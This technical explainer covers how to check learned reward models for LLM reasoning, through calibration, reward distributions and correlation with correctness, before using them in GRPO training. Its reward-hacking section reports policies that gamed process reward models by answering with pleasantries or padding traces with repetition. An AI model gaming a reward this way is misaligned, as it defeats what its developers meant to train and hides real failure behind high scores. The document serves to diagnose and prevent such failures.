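# Checking a learned reward for reasoning before training on it: calibration, reward distributions and correlation with correctness

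## How language models are trained on rewards for their reasoning

A large language model tends to solve hard problems more often when it writes out its working before it answers. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Each attempt is called a reasoning trace, and consists of the text the policy writes before its answer and the answer itself.

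For some problems, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one. For others, developers use a reward model, a second model that has learned from data to score traces. Reward models make mistakes, and reinforcement learning passes those mistakes on to the policy. That is the reason to examine a learned reward before training on it.

### One problem through the loop

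Consider this grade-school problem: A bakery bakes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20 rolls. How many remain? The answer is 16. The policy picks each word partly at random, so it can write different solutions to the same problem. Suppose it writes four. Trace 1 multiplies 3 by 12, subtracts 20 and ends at 16, with each step on its own line. Trace 2 reaches 16 in one short line. Trace 3 is laid out as clearly as trace 1 but miscalculates 3 × 12 as 32, so it ends at 12. Trace 4 adds 3 and 12 instead of multiplying them and ends at 5.

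Each trace now receives a reward. The update needs to know whether a trace did better or worse than the policy usually does on this problem, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, takes that comparison from the group itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, which needs an extra model of about the policy's own size to estimate the usual score. GRPO drops the extra model and uses the group's average. A trace with reward r has the advantage

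A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the trace, and a negative one lowers it. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the update. A clipping rule limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. The policy then generates new traces, and the process repeats.

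We can compare two rewards on the four bakery traces. The first gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The second uses invented scores to represent a learned reward model, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.229.

| Trace | Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Learned reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full working | 16 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.09 |
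| 2, one terse line | 16 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | −0.22 |
| 3, tidy but wrong | 12 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| 4, muddled | 5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.3 | −1.53 |

The learned reward in this example is reasonably good. It gives its highest score to a correct trace and its lowest to an incorrect one, and correct traces average 0.75, compared with 0.55 for incorrect ones. But the update still pushes the policy towards trace 3, which is incorrect, and slightly away from trace 2, which is correct.

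Adding a constant to all four rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change the advantages, so each advantage depends only on how a trace's reward compares with the others on the same problem. If all four rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. For example, rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, as large as those from the right-or-wrong reward. A learned reward rarely gives two different traces exactly the same score, so it continues to change the policy even when all four traces are right or all four are wrong.

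The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves. Some variants of GRPO leave the division out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that three treatments of the standard deviation performed about equally well. Their experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to noisy learned scores.

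### Where the reward comes from

The right-or-wrong reward in the table comes from a checker, a program that compares the trace's final answer with the known answer. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. R1-Zero had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that the checker could find it. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against test cases. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Training used 16 traces per question and no learned reward, and it raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

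DeepSeek deliberately left learned rewards out of this training because it had observed that policies exploit them at large scale. Retraining the reward model to keep up also takes computing power and complicates the process. These are strong reasons to use a checker where one exists.

A checker needs a known answer that a program can compare with the model's. Essays, advice and open-ended explanations have no such answer, so for general requests like these DeepSeek used reward models instead, including one that learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses. Developers also commonly have only worked solutions by experts, with no program to verify answers, no labels on individual steps and no human preferences between traces.

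Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn a reward in this situation. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's text. They object that imitation gives the model no way to compare alternative steps once its own reasoning departs from the expert's. Their method, named R-AIRL in the revised paper, trains a critic, a classifier that distinguishes good traces from bad ones, and uses its scores as rewards in GRPO. This learned reward is closer to a checker's reward than it first appears, because the critic's training data sorts the policy's traces by whether their answers match the expert's. But the critic can also score traces, and parts of traces, that no answer key covers.

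Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL on grade-school arithmetic (the GSM8K dataset), medical questions (MedReason) and mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro). These datasets include answers, so the researchers could track the policy's accuracy alongside the learned reward. A developer without an answer key could track only the learned reward.

### Scoring the whole trace or its steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to the finished trace, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, or even each token. On trace 3 of the bakery problem, a good PRM would give a low score to "3 × 12 = 32" but could still give a decent score to the decision to subtract 20.

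*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the appeal of process rewards to the sparseness of outcome rewards. When the only reward is a single number at the end, GRPO gives every token in the trace the same advantage, so it penalizes good steps in a failed trace along with the bad ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outcome reward can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process rewards can also speed up learning. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues added a process reward model and matched the accuracy of checker-based training in about 30% of the training steps.

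Researchers convert step scores into advantages in different ways. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores for the steps that end at or after it. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest step score as the value of the trace. Fanconi and colleagues average the token scores over the length of the trace and use that average as r in the GRPO formula. In experiments with the same PRM, Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed at training step 25 when they summed the scores, but stayed stable for more than 200 steps when they used the lowest score.

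Process rewards are expensive to learn from human labels, and the labels contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports an error rate of roughly 20% in PRM800K, a large and careful set of human judgements on individual steps. Step scores can also reward good form in responses that are wrong. *H$^2$R* (2026) adds a score for the quality of the reasoning to a correctness reward, and in its system 34.2% of incorrect responses received high process scores. Setting the process score to zero for every incorrect response raised accuracy from 39.13% to 45.65%. This fix requires knowing which responses are incorrect, which a developer without a checker cannot look up.

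### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more learned reward but does not improve, or gets worse, at what the reward was meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues documented a clear case. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. During training, a checker recorded how many answers were correct, but its results were not used to update the model. Training went well for most of the run, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training. At about step 270, the share of answers the checker marked correct fell sharply while the learned reward kept rising.

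The policy had stopped doing mathematics and answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only that step and the text before it, so its score for a harmless opening line cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. The pleasantries contained no mathematical errors, and the PRM gave them high rewards.

Cheng and colleagues had tested this PRM beforehand on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, where it scored 57.5, above the previous best of 56.5. It could also pick good answers out of 1,024 candidates. Those tests consisted of real attempts at problems, so they did not include responses such as "Thank you."

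Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone and called it inevitable. Giving the policy known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it in their main experiment and raised the average to 53.3%. Later results from Gadetsky and colleagues weaken the claim that the failure is inevitable. Using the same training set-up, they found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps with a PRM trained on human labels, but reached the end of training with no sign of hacking when the PRM was trained without any labels. Both PRMs failed on another base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The two PRMs had scored almost the same, 60.0% and 60.1%, when used to choose the best of eight answers, so that test did not predict the difference in training.

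Policies can also hack learned rewards in other ways. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the policy filled its reasoning traces with repetition, and its learned reward rose while its accuracy fell. DeepSeek saw performance on programming contests decline as the score from its helpfulness reward model rose, and used rewards of that type only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

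### Why examine the reward before training

A reward model with a few odd errors can still be good enough for grading a fixed set of traces. The same errors do more harm in training, because the policy's traces change in response to the scores. Each reward can be thought of as true quality plus some error, and the update favours traces with a large sum, whether quality or error made it large. If a pattern earns a high score by mistake, the next round of sampling contains more traces with that pattern. Pan and colleagues add that the policy's text moves further and further from what the reward model was trained on, so the scores become extrapolations. *DeepSeekMath* addressed this by retraining the reward model on fresh traces as the policy changed, mixing in 10% of older data.

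Finding this out by running the training is expensive. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. The policy wrote about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 steps of 512 traces each. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for their largest run and up to 16,000 for each of many test runs. Those projects used checkers, while R-AIRL needs additional compute to update its critic in alternation with the policy. By comparison, sampling 16 traces for each of 500 problems and scoring them once involves 8,000 traces, about 0.15% of the number in the R1-Zero run.

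Such a sample allows three checks. A calibration check tests whether a score, read as a probability, matches how often traces with that score are correct. Comparing the reward distributions of correct and incorrect traces shows how spread out each is and how far they overlap. Measuring correlation shows whether the reward rises and falls with correctness, or with surface features such as length and layout.

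All of these checks require traces for problems with known answers, so that each trace can be labeled correct (1) if its final answer matches the known answer and incorrect (0) if not. The traces should come from the policy that the developer intends to train, since the reward will have to score that policy's traces. A developer with only expert demonstrations can often take the known answers from the experts' solutions, holding some problems back from the reward model's training to use in the checks. If the answers are open-ended, people have to grade the traces by hand.

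## What the reward number means under each way of learning it

Before checking calibration, a developer has to know which event the scores are meant to predict. That depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose a reward model gives trace 1 of the bakery problem a score of 0.8. Under one training method, the score estimates that 80% of such traces are correct. Under another, it estimates that a particular policy would reach the right answer 80% of the time if it continued from this text. Under a third, it estimates that the text is four times as likely to come from an expert as from the policy. For many reward models, only the difference between two scores has meaning.

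### Classifiers trained on correct and incorrect traces

The most direct method is to collect traces with their correctness labels (y = 1 or 0) and train a model to output a score s between 0 and 1 with the cross-entropy loss (all logarithms here are natural):

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

If a model cannot distinguish between the traces in a group, it has to give them all the same score, s. When a fraction p of them are correct, its average loss on the group is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). This is lowest at s = p, so the ideal score for a trace is the success rate among the traces the model cannot distinguish from it. A model that could solve every problem itself would output only zeros and ones, while a weaker model would output values in between, and both could be perfectly calibrated.

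The loss leaves nothing arbitrary in this score, but the score depends on the mix of correct and incorrect traces in the training data, which developers often balance equally. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when a classifier learns to separate two equally weighted classes, its ideal log odds, log(s / (1 − s)), equal the logarithm of how many times more common the example is in one class than in the other. To get the probability that a particular policy's trace is correct, we have to add that policy's overall log odds of being right and convert the sum to a probability.

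For example, a score of 0.6 from a balanced classifier means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the policy solves 80% of problems, its own odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 6 to 1 and the true success rate at that score is 86%. This assumes that the policy's correct and incorrect traces otherwise resemble those in the training data. The classifier would fail a calibration check on this policy. In GRPO, the error might do no harm if the log odds are the reward, because the error adds the same constant to every trace's reward.

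### Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences

Reward models for human preferences usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the Bradley–Terry loss as the typical choice. It gives each response a score r, which can be any real number, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

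loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The ideal difference between two responses' scores equals the log odds that annotators prefer the first to the second. If trace 1 scores 2.0 and trace 3 scores 1.0, the model predicts that 73% of annotators' choices would favour trace 1. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same prediction and the same loss. Training only compares traces from the same problem, so adding 10 to the score of every bakery trace and subtracting 5 from every score on the next problem would not change the loss.

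GRPO also ignores such constants. But if a calibration check pools traces from many problems and bins them by score, the bins would mostly reflect the constants. The natural calibration test for a Bradley–Terry model uses pairs. If the model is calibrated, annotators should have chosen the higher-scoring trace in about 73% of the pairs with a score difference near 1.

The loss depends on the size of the score differences. Doubling them would raise the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. But benchmarks usually test only whether the model puts the two responses in the right order, and Razin and colleagues point out that this accuracy is the same however far apart the scores are.

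Developers can also build the pairs from correctness labels, always preferring a correct trace to an incorrect one. Let p_a and p_b be the chances that two independently sampled traces are correct, given what the model can detect in them. Among pairs with exactly one correct trace, the odds that it is trace a are p_a(1 − p_b) to p_b(1 − p_a). The logarithm of that ratio is the log odds that a is correct minus the log odds that b is, so the ideal score is a trace's log odds of correctness plus an unknown constant for each problem. Chances of 90% and 60% give a score difference of about 1.8, but so do chances of 50% and 14%, and developers can't tell from the scores alone which pair is right.

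### PRMs trained on sampled continuations

A process reward model trained on human step labels, such as those in PRM800K, estimates the probability that an annotator would accept the step. Developers often get cheaper labels from a policy instead. They cut a trace off after some step, let the policy finish it K times, and check the final answers. The PRM then trains with the cross-entropy loss towards the fraction of continuations that were correct. Its ideal score is

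V(prefix) = the probability that this policy, continuing from this prefix, reaches the correct answer

This score depends on which policy wrote the continuations. After the step "3 × 12 = 32" in trace 3, a policy that checks its arithmetic might recover 40% of the time, while one that doesn't would almost never recover. Scores of 0.4 and near 0 would each be calibrated for their own policy, but neither directly measures whether the step is right. The calibrated score also changes during training, because the policy being trained changes.

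The ideal score also depends on the labeling rule. Some developers label a prefix 1 if any of its K continuations succeeds, which makes the ideal score 1 − (1 − V)^K. With eight continuations, a prefix from which the policy succeeds 20% of the time (V = 0.2) has an ideal score of 0.83.

### Critics trained to tell the expert from the policy

A developer who has only expert demonstrations can still label traces by who wrote them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) used this idea for simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure move. In alternating updates, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to make its behaviour look more like the expert's.

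For language models, let pE be the probability that the expert writes a given trace for a problem, and pπ the probability that the policy does. The critic outputs D, its estimate that the trace came from the expert, and training maximizes the average of log D over expert traces plus the average of log(1 − D) over policy traces. A single trace contributes

pE log D + pπ log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative pE/D − pπ/(1 − D) to zero gives the ideal critic:

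D* = pE / (pE + pπ)

The reward in R-AIRL is the critic's log odds. Substituting D* gives

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(pE / pπ)

which is called the log density ratio. It is positive for traces the expert writes more often than the policy, and negative for traces the policy writes more often. Here are invented probabilities for the bakery problem, with an expert who nearly always shows full working and occasionally makes a slip:

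| Trace | Correct? | pE | pπ | D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full working | yes | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| 2, one terse line | yes | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −3.40 |
| 3, tidy but wrong | no | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −1.61 |
| 4, muddled | no | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −2.30 |

Trace 2 is correct but gets the lowest reward, because this expert almost never writes that way. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the reward measures resemblance to the expert. It tracks correctness only to the extent that the expert's traces differ from the policy's by being right more often. If this critic is calibrated, 70% of the traces it scores 0.7 in an equal mix of expert and policy text came from the expert.

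If the policy matches the expert exactly, pE = pπ for every trace, so D* is 1/2 and the reward is zero. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), from which GAIL borrows its classifier, shows that its method reaches its optimum only when the two distributions are equal. In the bakery example, a perfect copy of the expert would get 4% of its answers wrong through trace 3 alone and receive an average reward of zero. A policy that always wrote trace 1 would always be right but would receive log(0.94 / 1), or −0.06. When the policy nearly matches the expert, the true differences in reward are almost zero, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly magnifies the critic's remaining errors.

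Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered GAIL's critic unsuitable as a reward because it ends up at 0.5 for everything. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's known probability for an action, π, into the critic:

D = e^f / (e^f + π)

AIRL's discriminator D learns only the function f, and its log odds equal f − log π, where π is the policy's probability for the action. When the policy matches the expert, the log odds are zero and f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action. A developer can keep f as a reward. R-AIRL takes its name and its log-odds reward from AIRL, but its critic is an ordinary classifier without this structure, so training doesn't produce a separate f.

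### R-AIRL in the October 2025 version

In the first version of their paper, Fanconi and colleagues used small language models as critics, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in the main runs, and replaced the usual output layer with one that gives a single number per token. Each round of training had these steps:

1. The policy wrote 16 traces for each problem.
2. The researchers corrupted some expert and policy traces by flipping arithmetic signs, shifting numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier intermediate result.
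3. The critic trained on expert traces as positives, with the policy's traces and all the corrupted ones as negatives.
4. The critic's log odds at each token became that token's reward. The researchers standardized these rewards using the mean and standard deviation of the last-token rewards in the group.
5. Each token's advantage was the sum of the standardized rewards from that token onward, with later ones counting for less, and the policy updated on these advantages. The group also contained the expert's own trace, which gave the policy some direct imitation training.

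The critic scores each token using only the problem and the text so far, but the label applies to the whole trace. The ideal score at a token therefore compares how likely the expert and the policy are to produce the text up to that point. An early step that looks more like the policy's work than the expert's can lower the score of every later token.

Step 3 labels every trace the policy writes as a negative, including the correct ones. People wrote the expert solutions in GSM8K, and a language model writes the policy's, so a critic could do well by telling human writing from the model's. The corrupted expert traces counteract this because they have the expert's style but wrong numbers. An eight-billion-parameter Llama policy reached 31% accuracy without them and 49% with them.

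Fanconi and colleagues also tried a Wasserstein loss, which trains the critic to widen the gap between the average scores of expert and policy traces. The resulting score is neither a probability nor a log density ratio, so there is no value to calibrate it against. Accuracy fell for three of the four policies (from 49% to 33% for the same Llama model) but rose from 51% to 58% for Qwen2.5-3B.

### R-AIRL in the revised version

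The revised procedure changes which traces count as good:

1. The policy writes several traces for each problem, and the procedure compares their final answers with the expert's.
2. The positives are the expert traces and the policy traces whose answers agree with the expert's. The negatives are the policy traces that disagree, and corrupted expert traces.
3. Replay buffers store traces from earlier rounds, and the critic trains on these along with new ones.
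4. The critic scores the trace only at its end (sparse), at intervals along it, or at every token (dense). Where there are gaps, the procedure fills them in from the scored positions. It clips extreme scores, since log odds have no upper or lower limit.
5. The average score becomes the trace's reward in GRPO, the policy updates, and the next round begins with new traces.

The replay buffers have a precedent in AIRL. Fu and colleagues observed that a critic trained only on the latest policy can "forget" what it learned about earlier ones, so they mixed in samples from the previous 20 iterations. This makes the score's meaning less definite, because it now refers to a blend of recent policies.

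The effect of the new labels is easiest to see by counting. Take a group of training traces that the critic cannot tell apart. Let E be the number of expert traces in it, A the policy traces that agree with the expert's answer, N the policy traces that disagree, and C the corrupted ones. The ideal score for the group is the share of positives:

October 2025: D* = E / (E + A + N + C)

Revised: D* = (E + A) / (E + A + N + C)

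With invented counts for two styles of solution, the scores are:

| Style | E | A | N | C | October score | Revised score | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 50 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| One terse line | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The October critic gives terse solutions the lowest possible score, although 60% of them are correct. The revised critic gives them exactly their success rate, because no expert or corrupted traces share their style. This makes it much closer to a correctness classifier. Ablations in the revised paper support the view that answer agreement makes the reward reflect more than style.

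But the score is still not quite a probability of correctness. In the full-working row, the expert traces and their corrupted copies outnumber the policy's own traces and pull the score towards their fifty-fifty split. As a result, the revised critic ranks terse solutions slightly higher, even though the policy succeeds more often with full working. A critic that could spot the corruptions would separate those traces from the rest and reduce the distortion. The labels also record agreement with the expert, so if a demonstration ends in a wrong answer, the policy's correct traces on that problem are labelled negative.

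With the new labels, the reward also no longer vanishes once the policy matches the expert. The critic still has examples to tell apart as long as the policy sometimes disagrees with the demonstrated answer. A policy that had copied the fallible bakery expert would still receive lower scores for trace 3, if the demonstration for that problem was correct and the critic could detect the error.

The meaning of a score also depends on where the critic places it. A sparse score refers to the finished trace, so a developer can convert it to a probability with σ and compare it with the rate of agreement. A dense score refers to a prefix. For text that only the policy writes, it estimates the chance that the policy will reach the expert's answer from that prefix. A PRM trained on sampled continuations, with one continuation per prefix, has the same target. Near the start of a trace, that chance is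 close to the policy's overall success rate on the problem, however the trace continues. The average of the dense scores can be used as a reward, but it is not the log odds of any single event, and applying σ to it does not give a probability that the loss trained the critic to match.

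## Measuring whether a reward is calibrated

If a reward model is calibrated, about 80% of the traces it scores 0.8 are correct. With S for the score and Y for the correctness label, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s that the model gives

For a process reward model, Y records whether a continuation from the prefix reaches the right answer. The calibration condition applies to groups of traces, so no single trace can confirm or refute it. If a critic was trained to recognise the expert's traces, a developer could instead check its scores against who wrote each trace, but correctness is the relevant label for predicting whether the trained policy will solve problems.

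### Reliability diagrams and average gaps

The usual check sorts traces into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its success rate. A reliability diagram plots the success rates against the average scores. A calibrated reward's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mark overestimates. Suppose a reward model scores 100 traces, 60 of them correct, and gives only four different scores:

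| Score | Traces | Correct | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the traces:

ECE = Σ (traces in bin / all traces) × |average score − success rate|

Expected calibration error weights each bin's gap by its share of the traces, which here gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Average calibration error weights every non-empty bin equally, which gives 0.14. It is noisier, because a bin with three traces counts as much as one with three hundred. But it can give a useful warning before training, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring traces, and a bin that holds 1% of the traces now may hold most of them later.

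ECE and average calibration error can differ widely. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested a PRM on partial solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that solves only 0.4% of the problems in two years of the AIME competition. ECE was 0.24 and average calibration error was 0.49. We would expect an average calibration error of about 0.5 from any reward with scores in every bin, because when almost nothing succeeds, each bin's gap is about equal to its average score, and those scores average about 0.5 over evenly spaced bins. Fine-tuning the PRM to predict success rates lowered ECE to 0.004, but giving every partial solution a score of zero would have done about as well on these problems.

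### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label:

Brier = average of (s − y)²

If a reward gives score s to a trace that has probability p of being correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which equals (s − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on s, and it is zero when s = p, so the expected error is lowest when the score equals the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

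When all the traces in a bin share one score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Lower is better, despite the name. In the example it is 0.0145.
- Resolution is the weighted average of (bin success rate − overall success rate)². It measures how well the scores sort traces into groups with different success rates, and here it is 0.1005.
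- Uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall success rate. With 60% correct it is 0.24, whatever the reward model does.

The example's Brier score is therefore 0.0145 − 0.1005 + 0.24 = 0.154. ECE measures roughly what the reliability term does, but it ignores resolution, which reflects how well the reward separates good traces from bad.

The uncertainty term, p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the policy's success rate, also makes Brier scores hard to compare across policies. A reward that always outputs p̄ has a Brier score of 0.24 for a policy that is right 60% of the time, but 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Dividing the Brier score by p̄(1 − p̄) corrects for this. A result below 1 then means that the reward has a better Brier score than the constant.

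Park and colleagues also report a "positive Brier" score, which squares only the overestimates:

Positive Brier = average of max(s − y, 0)²

With labels of 0 and 1, the positive Brier score counts every incorrect trace with a score above zero as an overestimate, even if the reward is perfectly calibrated. It makes more sense when y is a success rate, which Park and colleagues estimated for each partial solution by letting the policy finish it eight times. On AIME problems attempted by R1-Qwen-7B, a stronger reasoning model, the PRM had a Brier score of 0.414 and a positive Brier score of 0.402, so nearly all of its squared error came from scores that were too high.

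Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 8, or about 0.03, so even a perfect PRM would have a Brier score of about 0.03 from this noise alone.

### A calibrated reward that teaches nothing

Suppose a reward model gives every trace 0.6, and 60% of the traces are correct. All the traces fall into one bin, where the average score equals the success rate, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, all of which comes from the uncertainty term in its decomposition. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. In GRPO, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the reward.

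A less obvious case is a reward that depends only on a problem's difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and the reward scores every trace with its problem's success rate. The table compares these rewards with the four-score example and with one that gives 0.12 to every correct trace and 0.11 to every incorrect one. The overall success rate is 60% in every case, and ECE uses ten equal-width bins.

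| Reward | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Effect in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | None |
| Problem's success rate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | None |
| Four-score example | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 | Depends on the scores within each problem |
| 0.12 if correct, 0.11 if not | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.00 | Same as a checker |

The last reward has by far the worst ECE and Brier score of the four. But GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so scores of 0.12 and 0.11 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. The difficulty reward does well on all three measures, but it gives every trace for the same problem the same score. A good Brier score pooled over many problems therefore doesn't show that a reward can provide a useful training signal.

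Existing PRMs show a similar mismatch between calibration and the ability to pick correct answers. Park and colleagues found that ReasonEval was already fairly well calibrated, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was not. They used each PRM to pick the best of 64 answers by R1-Qwen-7B to competition-style mathematics problems. A single answer was right 75.6% of the time. Picking with the Qwen PRM raised this to 86.4%, and picking with ReasonEval lowered it to 62.8%.

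A developer needs a calibrated reward when using its numerical value. For example, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up. That is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1, so a developer who relies on a reward of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 will make far too few attempts. Calibration is also needed to add a learned reward to a checker's reward, or to drop problems from training because their average score suggests they are too easy.

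### Turning scores into probabilities

ECE and the Brier score only make sense for scores that can be read as probabilities. If the reward is a log odds, σ converts it to a probability. Many PRMs output two logits, one for "good" and one for "bad", and σ of their difference gives the probability of "good". Subtracting the minimum from arbitrary scores and dividing by their range also puts them between 0 and 1, but there is no reason to expect them to match success rates.

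For scores on an arbitrary scale, a developer can fit a conversion on traces with known labels. Park and colleagues describe three standard methods:

- Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant T, chosen to minimise a measure such as the Brier score. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises.
- Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin.

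The developer should fit the conversion on some problems and measure calibration on others. Histogram binning gives an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it, even if the reward model is poor.

These conversions can change ECE a lot while doing little or nothing for training. When the reward is the log odds, temperature scaling divides every reward by the same T, and GRPO's standardization cancels it. Isotonic regression can change the relative sizes of the advantages and create ties, but it can't move a correct trace above an incorrect one that scored higher before. A poor ECE is therefore much less worrying than poor ranking if a simple conversion fixes it.

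### Bins and sample size

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the traces score 0.61 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half score 0.69 and are right 40% of the time. This reward ranks the traces backwards, but in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 the average score and the success rate are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.29.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. ECE takes absolute gaps, so random errors in the bins' success rates can't cancel out. In a perfectly calibrated bin with n traces and success rate p, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If traces are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated reward would have an average ECE of about 0.10 with 100 traces and about 0.03 with 1,000.

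With 8,000 traces, 16 for each of 500 problems, the figure would fall to about 0.01 if the traces were independent. But traces for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If all 16 always agreed and received the same score, the sample would be equivalent to only 500 traces and the figure would be about 0.04. A developer can account for this by resampling whole problems, recomputing ECE each time and using the spread of the results as the error bar.

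Ten equal-width bins are a common choice for computing ECE. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses them for PRMs that score solutions to problems with images. Published ECE values aren't strictly comparable if their bins differ or are unstated.

### Calibration in the R-AIRL ablations

The revised R-AIRL paper reports a case in which better calibration went with a worse policy. Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, varying the critic's training data. One run used the revised method's answer-agreement labels and another left them out. Pass@1 is the share of problems the trained policy solves in a single attempt.

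| Critic's labels | ECE | AUROC | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without answer agreement | 8% | 62% | 31% |
| With answer agreement | 22% | 77% | 56% |

A developer who chose between these critics by ECE would have picked the one whose policy solved 31% of the problems. Adding corrupted traces to the critic's negative examples raised AUROC further, to as much as 85%, but ECE stayed high, at 27–34%.

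The critic in the first row could have a low ECE without distinguishing correct traces from incorrect ones. The policy was right about 31% of the time, so a critic that scored most traces near 0.3 would have a small ECE, just as the constant reward does. The AUROC of 62% shows that the critic's scores carried a little information about correctness. Each run also trained its own policy, so the rows differ in more than the critic.

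The higher ECE in the other runs may come from the expert and corrupted traces in the critic's training mix, which can shift its scores away from the policy's own success rate. ECE is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

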